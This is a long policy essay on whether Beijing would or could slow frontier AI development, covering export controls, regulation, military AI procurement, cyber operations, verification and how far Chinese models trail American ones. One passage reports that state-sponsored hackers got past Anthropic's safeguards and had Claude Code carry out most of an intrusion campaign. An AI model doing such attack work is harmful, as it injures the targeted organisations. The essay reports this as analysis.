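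China's policy of promoting domestic chips has probably slowed the development of Chinese models, at least for a while. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's office, and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training. The failures delayed the model by months. Beijing was evidently willing to risk some progress at the frontier for self-reliance, although officials may not have expected the runs to fail.

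Beijing also controls how AI companies and their technology leave the country. Chinese companies must register with the securities regulator before they list abroad, including in Hong Kong. In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

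The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed restricting the export of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of the most powerful models. A model would be covered if it was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Companies could still sell access to such models over the internet, and open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. A temporary duty to register exports of these technologies took effect on 16 October, and it also covers deals that would put the technologies' Chinese owners under foreign control.

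None of these controls limits how fast a company may train a model, but if Beijing ordered a slowdown, they would make the order harder to evade. A developer that tried to move to Singapore would have trouble taking its weights or researchers along.

### Could Beijing order a slowdown?

The best evidence that the Chinese state could slow AI development is its campaign against internet companies in 2020–22. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had criticised the regulators in a speech shortly before. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. That summer, they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from Chinese app stores just after it listed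 in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. Regulators also approved no new video games for more than eight months.

China's technology companies lost over $1 trillion in market value during the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020, and none of them openly resisted. If the leadership cared enough, it could surely make about eight AI developers postpone their training runs.

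But the campaign had domestic causes, such as financial risk, monopoly and the companies' control of data, and it eased in 2022 as economic growth weakened. In February 2025 Xi Jinping shook hands with Ma at a meeting for private entrepreneurs, which DeepSeek's founder also attended. Many officials and investors probably remember the campaign as an expensive mistake, which may have made a similar order less likely. And regulators were restraining shopping, games and tutoring while the government urged investors to put their money into chips and other advanced technology, a favoured group that now includes AI.

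Beijing's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a closer parallel in one respect, because mining, like AI training, takes place in buildings full of specialised chips. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then returned to about a fifth by September because miners had gone underground. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since it needs thousands of expensive chips working together and a team that everyone in the industry knows. Smaller experiments could continue in secret much more easily.

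Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering generative AI to the public. Much of the assessment is about political content. Under the accompanying standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. This system can delay a release, as it did for months in 2023, but it does not apply to a company's internal research and development. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a much more capable model, and use it to develop the next one, without filing anything.

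The rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, target companion apps and similar products. The December 2025 draft required companies to interrupt users who had been talking to a companion for two hours and to step in if someone showed signs of dependence. A service with a million registered users would need a security assessment. A few months before the draft, the State Council had listed companionship apps among the products it wanted to promote. Beijing is evidently willing to support an AI product and still restrict it as soon as officials worry about its social effects.

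China had no comprehensive national AI law by November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, had promised in July to speed up work on one, as the technology site IT之家 reported, and repeated the promise on 3 November. In the meantime, officials rely on separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and on nearly 200 technical standards (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

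The November announcement could lead to regulators having a clear legal basis for stopping a training run for the first time, if the final law applies to models before release. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the planned rules would cover models from development to operation, as well as data and computing power. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Bloomberg saw the plan as an attempt to deal with loss of control and cyberattacks.

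The commission, which is in charge of economic planning, also promised transition periods, trial zones with looser rules, regular removal of outdated provisions and continued support for open models. Its officials sound more intent on keeping the industry out of trouble than on holding it back. A government adviser said in December that development was "paramount" (The Free Press Journal).

The state is also building some of the tools it would need to enforce a limit, though for other purposes. The draft export rules contain a working definition of a frontier model, which regulators could reuse for a cap on training. The planned platform for monitoring computing power might show which companies were using unusually large amounts. It would be less useful for private data centres that stayed outside the network, and of no use for those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

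### Why Beijing might not want to

The growth target is the most obvious reason for the Chinese state not to order a slowdown. The leadership wants AI to raise productivity because China cannot rely on property as it once did, its consumers are spending cautiously, and its population is ageing. An order that took chatbots out of offices or robots out of factories would contradict most of the leadership's plans to 2030.

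But Beijing could slow frontier development without restricting adoption. It could cap the computing power used for the largest training runs and still let every hospital and factory use existing models. China could still meet most of its AI Plus targets, because adoption depends more on price and staff training than on the next generation of models. Economic growth is therefore a strong reason not to halt AI, but a much weaker reason not to slow its development. That reason becomes stronger over several years if the cap delays agents that could do far more work than today's.

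Competition among provinces is another obstacle to slowing AI development. Local officials win promotion partly by carrying out national priorities, and each wants a local AI industry. Hangzhou has Alibaba and DeepSeek, Beijing has Moonshot and Z.ai, and Shenzhen has Tencent. A city that had invested in one of these companies would have reason to interpret an order to slow down loosely. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. In its 2026 report, the Chinese government promised to list what local governments may and may not do to attract investment, and to act against "rat race" competition, meaning price wars and overcapacity. The central government is already trying to restrain the provinces for economic reasons, and is finding it difficult.

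Chinese officials have pressed makers of solar panels and electric cars to stop undercutting one another. If Beijing wanted to slow AI development, it could extend this campaign to press AI developers to train fewer models. Tencent's shareholders might welcome such an order if Alibaba had to obey it too.

China's pursuit of self-reliance counts both for and against a slowdown. Huawei and other chipmakers need large orders to improve their products, and a cap on training would take away some of their most demanding customers. But the chips could go to companies that use AI instead of training it. Holding back while American export controls remain in place would trouble Beijing more, because a pause would then look like accepting second place permanently.

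### Is Beijing racing towards human-level AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to develop AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Other observers think China's leaders mainly want useful applications.

There is some evidence for a race. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, told officials to pay attention to developing general AI. The Five-Year Plan goes further and commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year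 plan* argues that the reference matters because goals in a five-year plan usually affect whether provincial leaders are promoted. The plan also calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, and the work report of the same month calls for the government to launch such projects. The proposed export controls treat the weights of top models as strategic goods.

The wording is cautious, though. Trivium thinks "explore" means Beijing is not yet convinced that today's methods are the only route to more general AI, or does not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. The forum post's author complains that China devoted less than half a sentence in a 140-page document to what he considers the most important invention in history. The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AI that is useful for many purposes, without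 implying that it matches humans at everything.

The government's actions are better evidence than a phrase of whether it thinks AGI is close and decisive. If it did, it would probably gather the country's best chips and researchers in one project. Instead, they are spread across rival companies, and public computing centres have stood partly idle. Officials pressed DeepSeek to use chips that delayed its next model. They also encourage developers to publish their weights, which makes them available to everyone, including the United States. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

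Those who believe China is racing can reply that Beijing is planning for a longer race, in which it makes sense to lose a few months now to have chips that Washington cannot cut off later. Open models also attract foreign developers who improve them. And China might be pursuing general AI by another route. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, describes Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI and who favour robots that learn from the physical world, or systems modelled on the brain. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, likewise expects the planners to back robots and brain-computer interfaces, but adds that their enthusiasm does not guarantee success.

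On balance, the evidence suggests that China's central government is more focused on applying AI than on racing to AGI. DeepSeek's founder may well want AGI more than the State Council does. But the government still has some interest in the frontier. It has funded research on several routes to AGI and can put more money into whichever one begins to work.

If Beijing is racing for AGI, it might speed up when American companies slowed, or it might accept an agreement if its motive is mainly defensive. If it is pursuing applications, it would continue much as before. In that case, a cap on the largest training runs might be fairly easy for Beijing to accept, because it would do little to hinder the goals of its plans. Beijing would probably want something it values more in return, such as access to chips.

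An American slowdown might also change Beijing's priorities. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their models could almost do AI research on their own, they would signal to Chinese leaders that human-level AI was achievable and close. The Chinese government, having cared mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals, might then conclude that it had underestimated the dangers or benefits of more advanced AI.

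## What do the two militaries want from AI, and would they hold back?

Beijing could cap the largest training runs and still meet most of its economic goals, but its military might object. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and it wants AI to help it find weak points in the American forces that might intervene. Most of the AI the PLA has publicly tried to buy is so specialised that a slowdown at the frontier would not affect it much. The main exception is cyber operations, where both militaries have good reason to want the best general models.

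### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three stages. Mechanization gave it modern machines, informatization connects the machines through networks, and intelligentization adds AI. Intelligentized warfare is their term for war in which AI is central to command, sensing and weapons. The stages overlap, and the official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. The PLA is still working out the theory, so the term describes an ambition more than a way of fighting its units have mastered.

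Since 2021, PLA writers have called their core concept multi-domain precision warfare. If an American carrier group approached Taiwan, satellites, radars and drones would each detect part of it, and software would combine their data into one picture. AI would look for a weak point, such as a supply ship or a communications link, and suggest which missile unit, jammer or hacking team should attack it. A commander would decide, and the sensors would then check the damage. China has more than 500 satellites that can carry out surveillance, and the Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. Much of the difficulty of striking a moving ship at that range is finding it.

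The PLA is also drawn to AI because it does not fully trust its officers' decisions. It has not fought a war in decades, and corruption investigations have removed or sidelined several of its most senior commanders.

Drones get the most publicity. They and pilotless combat aircraft designed to fly beside crewed jets were the focus of China's military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The U.S. Department of Defense judged that the unmanned systems Chinese companies advertised in 2024 generally still needed a person to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions, and that the companies' claims about advanced swarms described future capabilities.

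Chinese military writers seem to be motivated by both opportunity and defence. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 articles from 2020–22 by officers, defence engineers and academics. The writers saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, and many worried that the PLA was behind in using it. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, and people who want money for military research have reason to emphasise both the opportunity and the danger.

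### American programmes and the two budgets

The American military wants much the same things from AI. The Chinese entries in the table come from requests for proposals, in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. Researchers at CSET analysed these requests in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, and in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick.

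| Use | What the PLA has asked for | What the United States has |
|---|---|---|
| **Command** | Software that predicts political events and helps plan operations | Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps select targets |
| **Drones** | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles | Replicator, a programme begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones; pilotless jets to accompany fighters |
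| **Targeting** | Combined sonar, satellite and radar data for finding ships and submarines | Project Maven, which has used AI to analyse drone footage since 2017 |
| **Cyber** | A training system linked to DeepSeek, with "intelligent attack" functions | Mostly secret |
| **Staff work** | DeepSeek for translation, summaries and drafting | GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial models |

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its workforce of millions in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini and promising to add xAI's Grok, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to give its staff new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. The American military therefore gets much of its general-purpose AI from the companies that would have to slow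 down. If they delayed their public releases, the Pentagon would have to wait too, unless they made an exception for it.

For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for flying drones. It had never listed autonomous systems separately before. The $13.4 billion was a little over 1% of the department's total of about $960 billion. It is a poor measure of American military spending on AI, because it pays largely for the vehicles themselves and leaves out much of the AI in other programmes, such as intelligence software.

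Chinese spending is far more uncertain. The announced defence budget for 2024 was $231 billion, but the U.S. Department of Defense puts the real total at $304–377 billion. China does not publish its spending on military procurement or research, let alone on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) provides the best public count, $535.5 million in AI-related PLA contracts across 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon's low and high estimates for 2024 alone differ by $73 billion, more than 130 times that amount, so the budget estimates cannot show whether China has a very large military AI programme.

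### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 PLA notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. Of these, 2,090 gave the contract's value, which averaged about $256,000. The PLA published 1,249 such notices between May and December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. The count excludes secret contracts and is missing some notices from early 2023, so it is better evidence of who sells to the PLA than of how much the PLA spends.

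The companion study of requests covers more than 9,000 documents from the same two years. Probasco and colleagues had a language model translate them, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by their sound, work out satellites' orbits, and measure bomb damage from drone pictures. It also asked for a library of deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) that could draw on material in at least ten languages. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

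The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether any of it worked or whether a unit ever used it. The researchers did not count requests by purpose because too many were vague or covered several tasks. The quotations are also hard for others to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them.

China's policy for getting civilian technology into the armed forces is called military-civil fusion. From 1978, Deng Xiaoping asked arms manufacturers to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007 so that technology would also flow from the civilian economy to the military, and Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. It works through research funds, joint laboratories, industrial parks and conferences, and through changes to procurement that let civilian companies compete with state-owned arms manufacturers.

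Civilian companies now win much of this work. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and they won 764 contracts, more than either state companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. But eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state companies or research institutions with established military ties, such as the arms manufacturer Norinco. Some of the supposedly private companies probably have state owners they do not mention. Many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

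The study does not establish that China's military-civil fusion policy caused any of this. Chinese companies might have sold AI to the PLA anyway because military contracts can be more profitable than civilian ones. The American government also buys from technology companies, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse than an American one.

### DeepSeek in uniform

The PLA has asked for commercial language models by name. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Others wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months of 2025. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year indicating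 the use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld (2025).

These counts rest on the same kind of document and probably overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence work. It thinks the PLA and Chinese defence companies have very likely adapted both Chinese and foreign models. In 2024, Reuters reported one case in which researchers linked to the PLA built a military intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

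None of this shows that DeepSeek works for the military. But its models are open-weight, so a defence contractor can adapt one without the company's permission, and the PLA benefits from advanced commercial models without paying to develop them. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading developers would slow the PLA as well. They are defending chip restrictions, but the argument applies equally to passive slowing, because that would also leave the PLA with fewer advanced models to download.

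### Does a military need the best models?

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick. It wanted to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures, which help sensors recognise a target. Both models are much smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has at least 2 trillion parameters. The laboratory could already download both, and an American slowdown would not have taken them away.

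Much of what the PLA wants depends even less on frontier models. A program that recognises submarines needs recordings of submarines, which chatbot companies cannot supply. A drone needs a battery, a radio link that the enemy cannot jam, and a small model that runs on its own chip. China is also very good at mass production. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. In a war over Taiwan, a few thousand extra drones of adequate quality might well be more useful than a better language model.

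Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued that America's military leadership "may turn on" winning at the frontier. The best argument for his view is that general models are becoming useful for tasks that used to need special software. Staff officers, for example, use general reasoning to read reports in several languages, judge what an opponent is likely to do and rewrite plans that fail. A very capable model could also write better software for drones. And if AI systems soon take over AI research, a lead in general models might produce a lead in nearly everything else.

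The American military already uses frontier models in operations. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the public does not know what Claude contributed, or whether a model from two years earlier would have done as well.

Chhabra himself warned that the United States could lead at the frontier and still lose the longer contest if its government adopted AI too slowly. Probasco and colleagues agree that having the best models does not guarantee that American forces will use AI better than the PLA. A military can spend years connecting its sensors, training its staff and learning when to trust the software. During an American slowdown of a year or two, the PLA could make a lot of progress on this work with models that already exist. The Pentagon could too, which weakens the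 claim that slowing frontier development would disarm the United States.

The case that militaries need the best models therefore rests mainly on AI becoming much more capable than it is now. People who expect this within a few years have reason to worry about frontier models even if nearly everything the PLA buys today is mundane.

### Cyber operations

The need for the best models is much clearer in cyber operations. A program that recognises ships is good enough once it does so reliably. But an attacker looking for flaws in software is competing with defenders looking for the same flaws, so a good model is not enough if the defenders have a better one. Attack software also needs no factory, and one capable model can run as thousands of copies.

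Slowing AI development could make cyber defence harder if the United States did it alone, but easier if China slowed too. Suppose American defenders find a flaw as soon as their best model can, hospitals and power companies take 12 months to install the repair, and Chinese models reach the same ability seven months after the American ones. Chinese attackers can then exploit the flaw for five months. If the United States slowed alone until its lead had shrunk to four months, they would have eight months. If both countries slowed to half speed while the United States was seven months ahead, Chinese models would need 14 months to catch up with what American ones could already do, by which time the repairs would be in place.

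The numbers are invented, and attackers could gain more time by studying a published repair to learn what was wrong. But the example shows why cyber specialists might oppose unilateral restraint and still favour a mutual slowdown. It also shows the value of giving defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

In November 2025, Anthropic, an American frontier AI developer, reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that China is dangerous, but the report also embarrassed the company, because the hackers had got past its safeguards.

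China did not need frontier AI for the intrusions that worry Washington most. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, hackers hid inside American infrastructure, apparently so that they could disrupt it during a war. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers spied on telephone companies. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Chinese state-affiliated hackers were using AI in 2024 to scout networks, trick people and refine commands. The department thought China could already disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks. Attackers do not need the best model to find old flaws, which many organisations leave unrepaired for years.

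Even so, a cap on frontier training would set the two militaries back more in cyber operations than anywhere else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese generals could argue for catching up on the same grounds.

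### How American restraint would look from Beijing

Chinese planners would have little reason to feel safer if OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while the Pentagon kept buying drones and putting AI into its command systems. Most of the American programmes that threaten Chinese ships could continue with existing models. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that Beijing believes both American parties want to contain China, and that PLA writings show considerable anxiety about American competition. In the same report, the department says the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China and promises to deter it through military strength, and a Chinese reader would probably pay more attention to that promise.

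Some forms of restraint could even look threatening to China. If a company kept a powerful model from the public but gave it to American agencies and selected partners, it would be acting cautiously by its own standards, but China would see a capability that only its rival had. The Chinese analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun reacted to its limited release in roughly this way. Halting work on more capable models would reassure China more than limiting who can use them.

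Planners would also ask whether American companies can hold back if their government objects. In February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Because Chinese officers plan for war, they would probably conclude that Washington would punish a company that refused its military and find another supplier, though they could also take the episode as proof that an American company can refuse.

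The PLA is unlikely to hold back before its deadline at the end of 2027, whatever the West does. It can work toward that goal with the models it already has, and a general who told Xi that the PLA should pause because the Americans had would be putting his career at great risk. If the party leadership ordered a slowdown, it would have to satisfy the military, among other groups. The generals might accept a cap on the largest training runs more readily than a limit on military AI itself, because the cap would not affect sonar programs, drones or most planning software. They would object most on behalf of their cyber forces.

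### Could either side check?

A limit on frontier training would be easier to verify than a limit on military AI, because large data centres are hard to hide. The sixteen chips that the PLA laboratory wanted would fit in a cupboard, where no satellite could find them. Nobody could tell from outside whether they were being used for military work, such as analysing infrared images of aircraft carriers, or for civilian work, such as analysing infrared images of volcanoes.

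Large data centres would still be difficult to inspect because they can serve both commercial and military purposes. Google trains Gemini and supplies it to the Pentagon. Chinese inspectors checking whether Google had stopped training might come close to military secrets, and the Pentagon would surely object. Alibaba's data centres would pose the same problem if the PLA used them. A July 2024 document described by McFaul and Bresnick shows a PLA unit trying to rent computing power that included restricted Nvidia chips.

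Without inspections, each side has to rely on what the other publishes. China can read American budget requests, congressional testimony and companies' stock-market filings, but these leave out secret programmes. The United States has been able to read PLA procurement documents, but the ones CSET studied have disappeared from the internet. If the PLA stopped publishing requests for AI, even a complete set of these documents would not show whether it had stopped buying AI or started buying it in secret.

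Verification also requires regular talks between officers, and China tends to cancel military talks when it is angry. In November 2024, the PLA refused a meeting with the American defence secretary, and late that year it ignored a request for a call from the most senior American officer. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks Beijing grants or withholds such contacts as a reward or punishment. An inspection agreement would not reassure anyone for long if it stopped working whenever the United States sold weapons to Taiwan.

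### What the two presidents have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The agreement rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself, but it still lets both countries use AI to detect an incoming attack, advise a president with a few minutes to decide, or guide the missiles after launch. A president who relied on a mistaken AI warning would still count as being in control under the agreement. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022 and Xi is unlikely to want a computer to make that decision for him.

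The other understanding dates from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne quotes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese official, so Bessent's account is weak evidence of what Xi accepted.

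The promise's effect depends on what counts as a major action and how closely a person has to be involved. If an officer orders a drone swarm to attack a harbour, a human has been involved, even if the drones select which ships to sink. A long cyber intrusion before a war might not count as a major action. The Pentagon's rules already require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the United States may have promised little new.

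Neither understanding limits how fast a country may develop AI, how much computing power it may use or what it may sell to its military. Bessent stressed that the agreement in Shenzhen had "nothing to do with competition". The two governments can evidently agree on who should give the orders, but we learn very little from this about whether they would agree to slow down. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments on decision-support systems are unlikely, though they hope talks could lead to shared norms.

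Checking either promise would be harder than counting chips. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

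## How far would Chinese progress slow because there was less to follow?

If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, even if nobody in China decided to hold back. How much that would slow them depends on how far behind they are and how much of their speed comes from following American work.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models, a field that Chinese developers dominate, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

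The four-month figure is lower partly because it covers only 2026 and partly because it measures the gap differently. The same open-weight gap is eight points on Epoch's index, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace since September 2024 (14 points a year, by Epoch AI's trend estimate). Both figures can be right because models improve in jumps. When a new American model scores eight points above a Chinese model that no earlier American model had beaten, the Chinese model falls eight points behind in one day.

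Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A joint American and British government assessment placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber capabilities, although Moonshot claimed the model was comparable to Claude Fable (CFR).

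The smallest estimate of the gap comes from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. War on the Rocks cites the Index's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The lead was 17% in 2023. If the 2.7% refers to a rating of about 1,500, the gap is 40 points, and voters would choose the American answer about 56% of the time. Many people ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes show little about the hardest tasks. We also can't convert a percentage of a rating into a number of months.

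As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the estimates in months mostly show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. China might need longer than that to reach today's American level if it had no American models to follow.

Any single comparison also depends on who released a model most recently. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September (Associated Press, *As the World Debates the Risks of AI*, 2026). By late November the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A change in the index's method in the meantime accounts for some of the difference (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

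These figures all leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, making it about nine months. The size of that adjustment is one writer's judgement, but it is fairly certain that the figures understate the lead.

### What Chinese developers gain by following

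Distillation lets a developer skip much of the most expensive part of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have no better models to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, which can take an enormous number of attempts. Reinforcement learning and related methods now use more than half of American companies' compute, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

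DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, and a developer that wants to match a frontier model needs far more data, as well as chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains that the result depends on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much compute it has for training on them.

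Followers also save money on experiments. Once OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, other companies knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had done it. It also notes that researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from what companies publish. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

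Chinese developers can also use American models as research assistants, which Anthropic lists among the ways they keep up. If AI does more of the work of AI research, an engineer in Beijing may gain more from using Claude to write training code than from copying its answers.

A slowdown would affect these channels at different speeds. American companies would release fewer new models for Chinese developers to copy and would prove fewer new methods, but their existing models and published ideas would still be available. Chinese developers who were seven months behind would still have that much American progress to absorb, so passive slowing would begin gradually and grow as they caught up.

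The largest figures for distillation come from the companies that complain about it. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Chinese developers, about 13 million of them with MiniMax. In September, it reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months, including over 151 million to Alibaba in three months (80,000 Hours). Much of the copying involved coding, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones.

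These counts show that Chinese companies want Claude's answers, but they don't measure how much the answers improved their models. Anthropic also uses the counts to argue for tighter export controls. China denies the accusations. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data taken illicitly from American labs, but Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter rejecting the charge that the model was based on stolen material, according to CEPA, a think tank. OpenAI signed it a few days later. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique that Americans have recast as theft.

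Passive slowing depends on whether copying helps, not on whether it is legal or fair. ByteDance may provide some evidence, because its founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. If ByteDance keeps up with Alibaba and Moonshot over the next year or two, distillation probably matters less than Anthropic believes.

### How much of the lead would compute explain?

ChinaTalk describes how the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated how much time China gains by following American labs. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the leading American labs' sixteenfold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP used results such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch measures.

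Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' claim that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk considers this the best work on the question but admits that the evidence is scarce and that other estimates vary widely. The close match with Epoch's figure is also weaker support than it seems. If the real lead is nine months once hidden models are counted, either following recovers only about four months or compute is worth more than IFP thinks.

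The compute ratio is uncertain as well. In a separate report, IFP puts the American advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about eight months. Citing an American industry estimate, IFP says that stopping distillation could add roughly seven months. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has used a ratio of five. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. The table converts each ratio to months, at 3.25 months per doubling, and subtracts Epoch's seven-month lead.

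| Source of the ratio | American compute ÷ Chinese | Lead from compute alone (months) | Left for following to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | 16 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| IFP, separate report | 10 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security | 5.3 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

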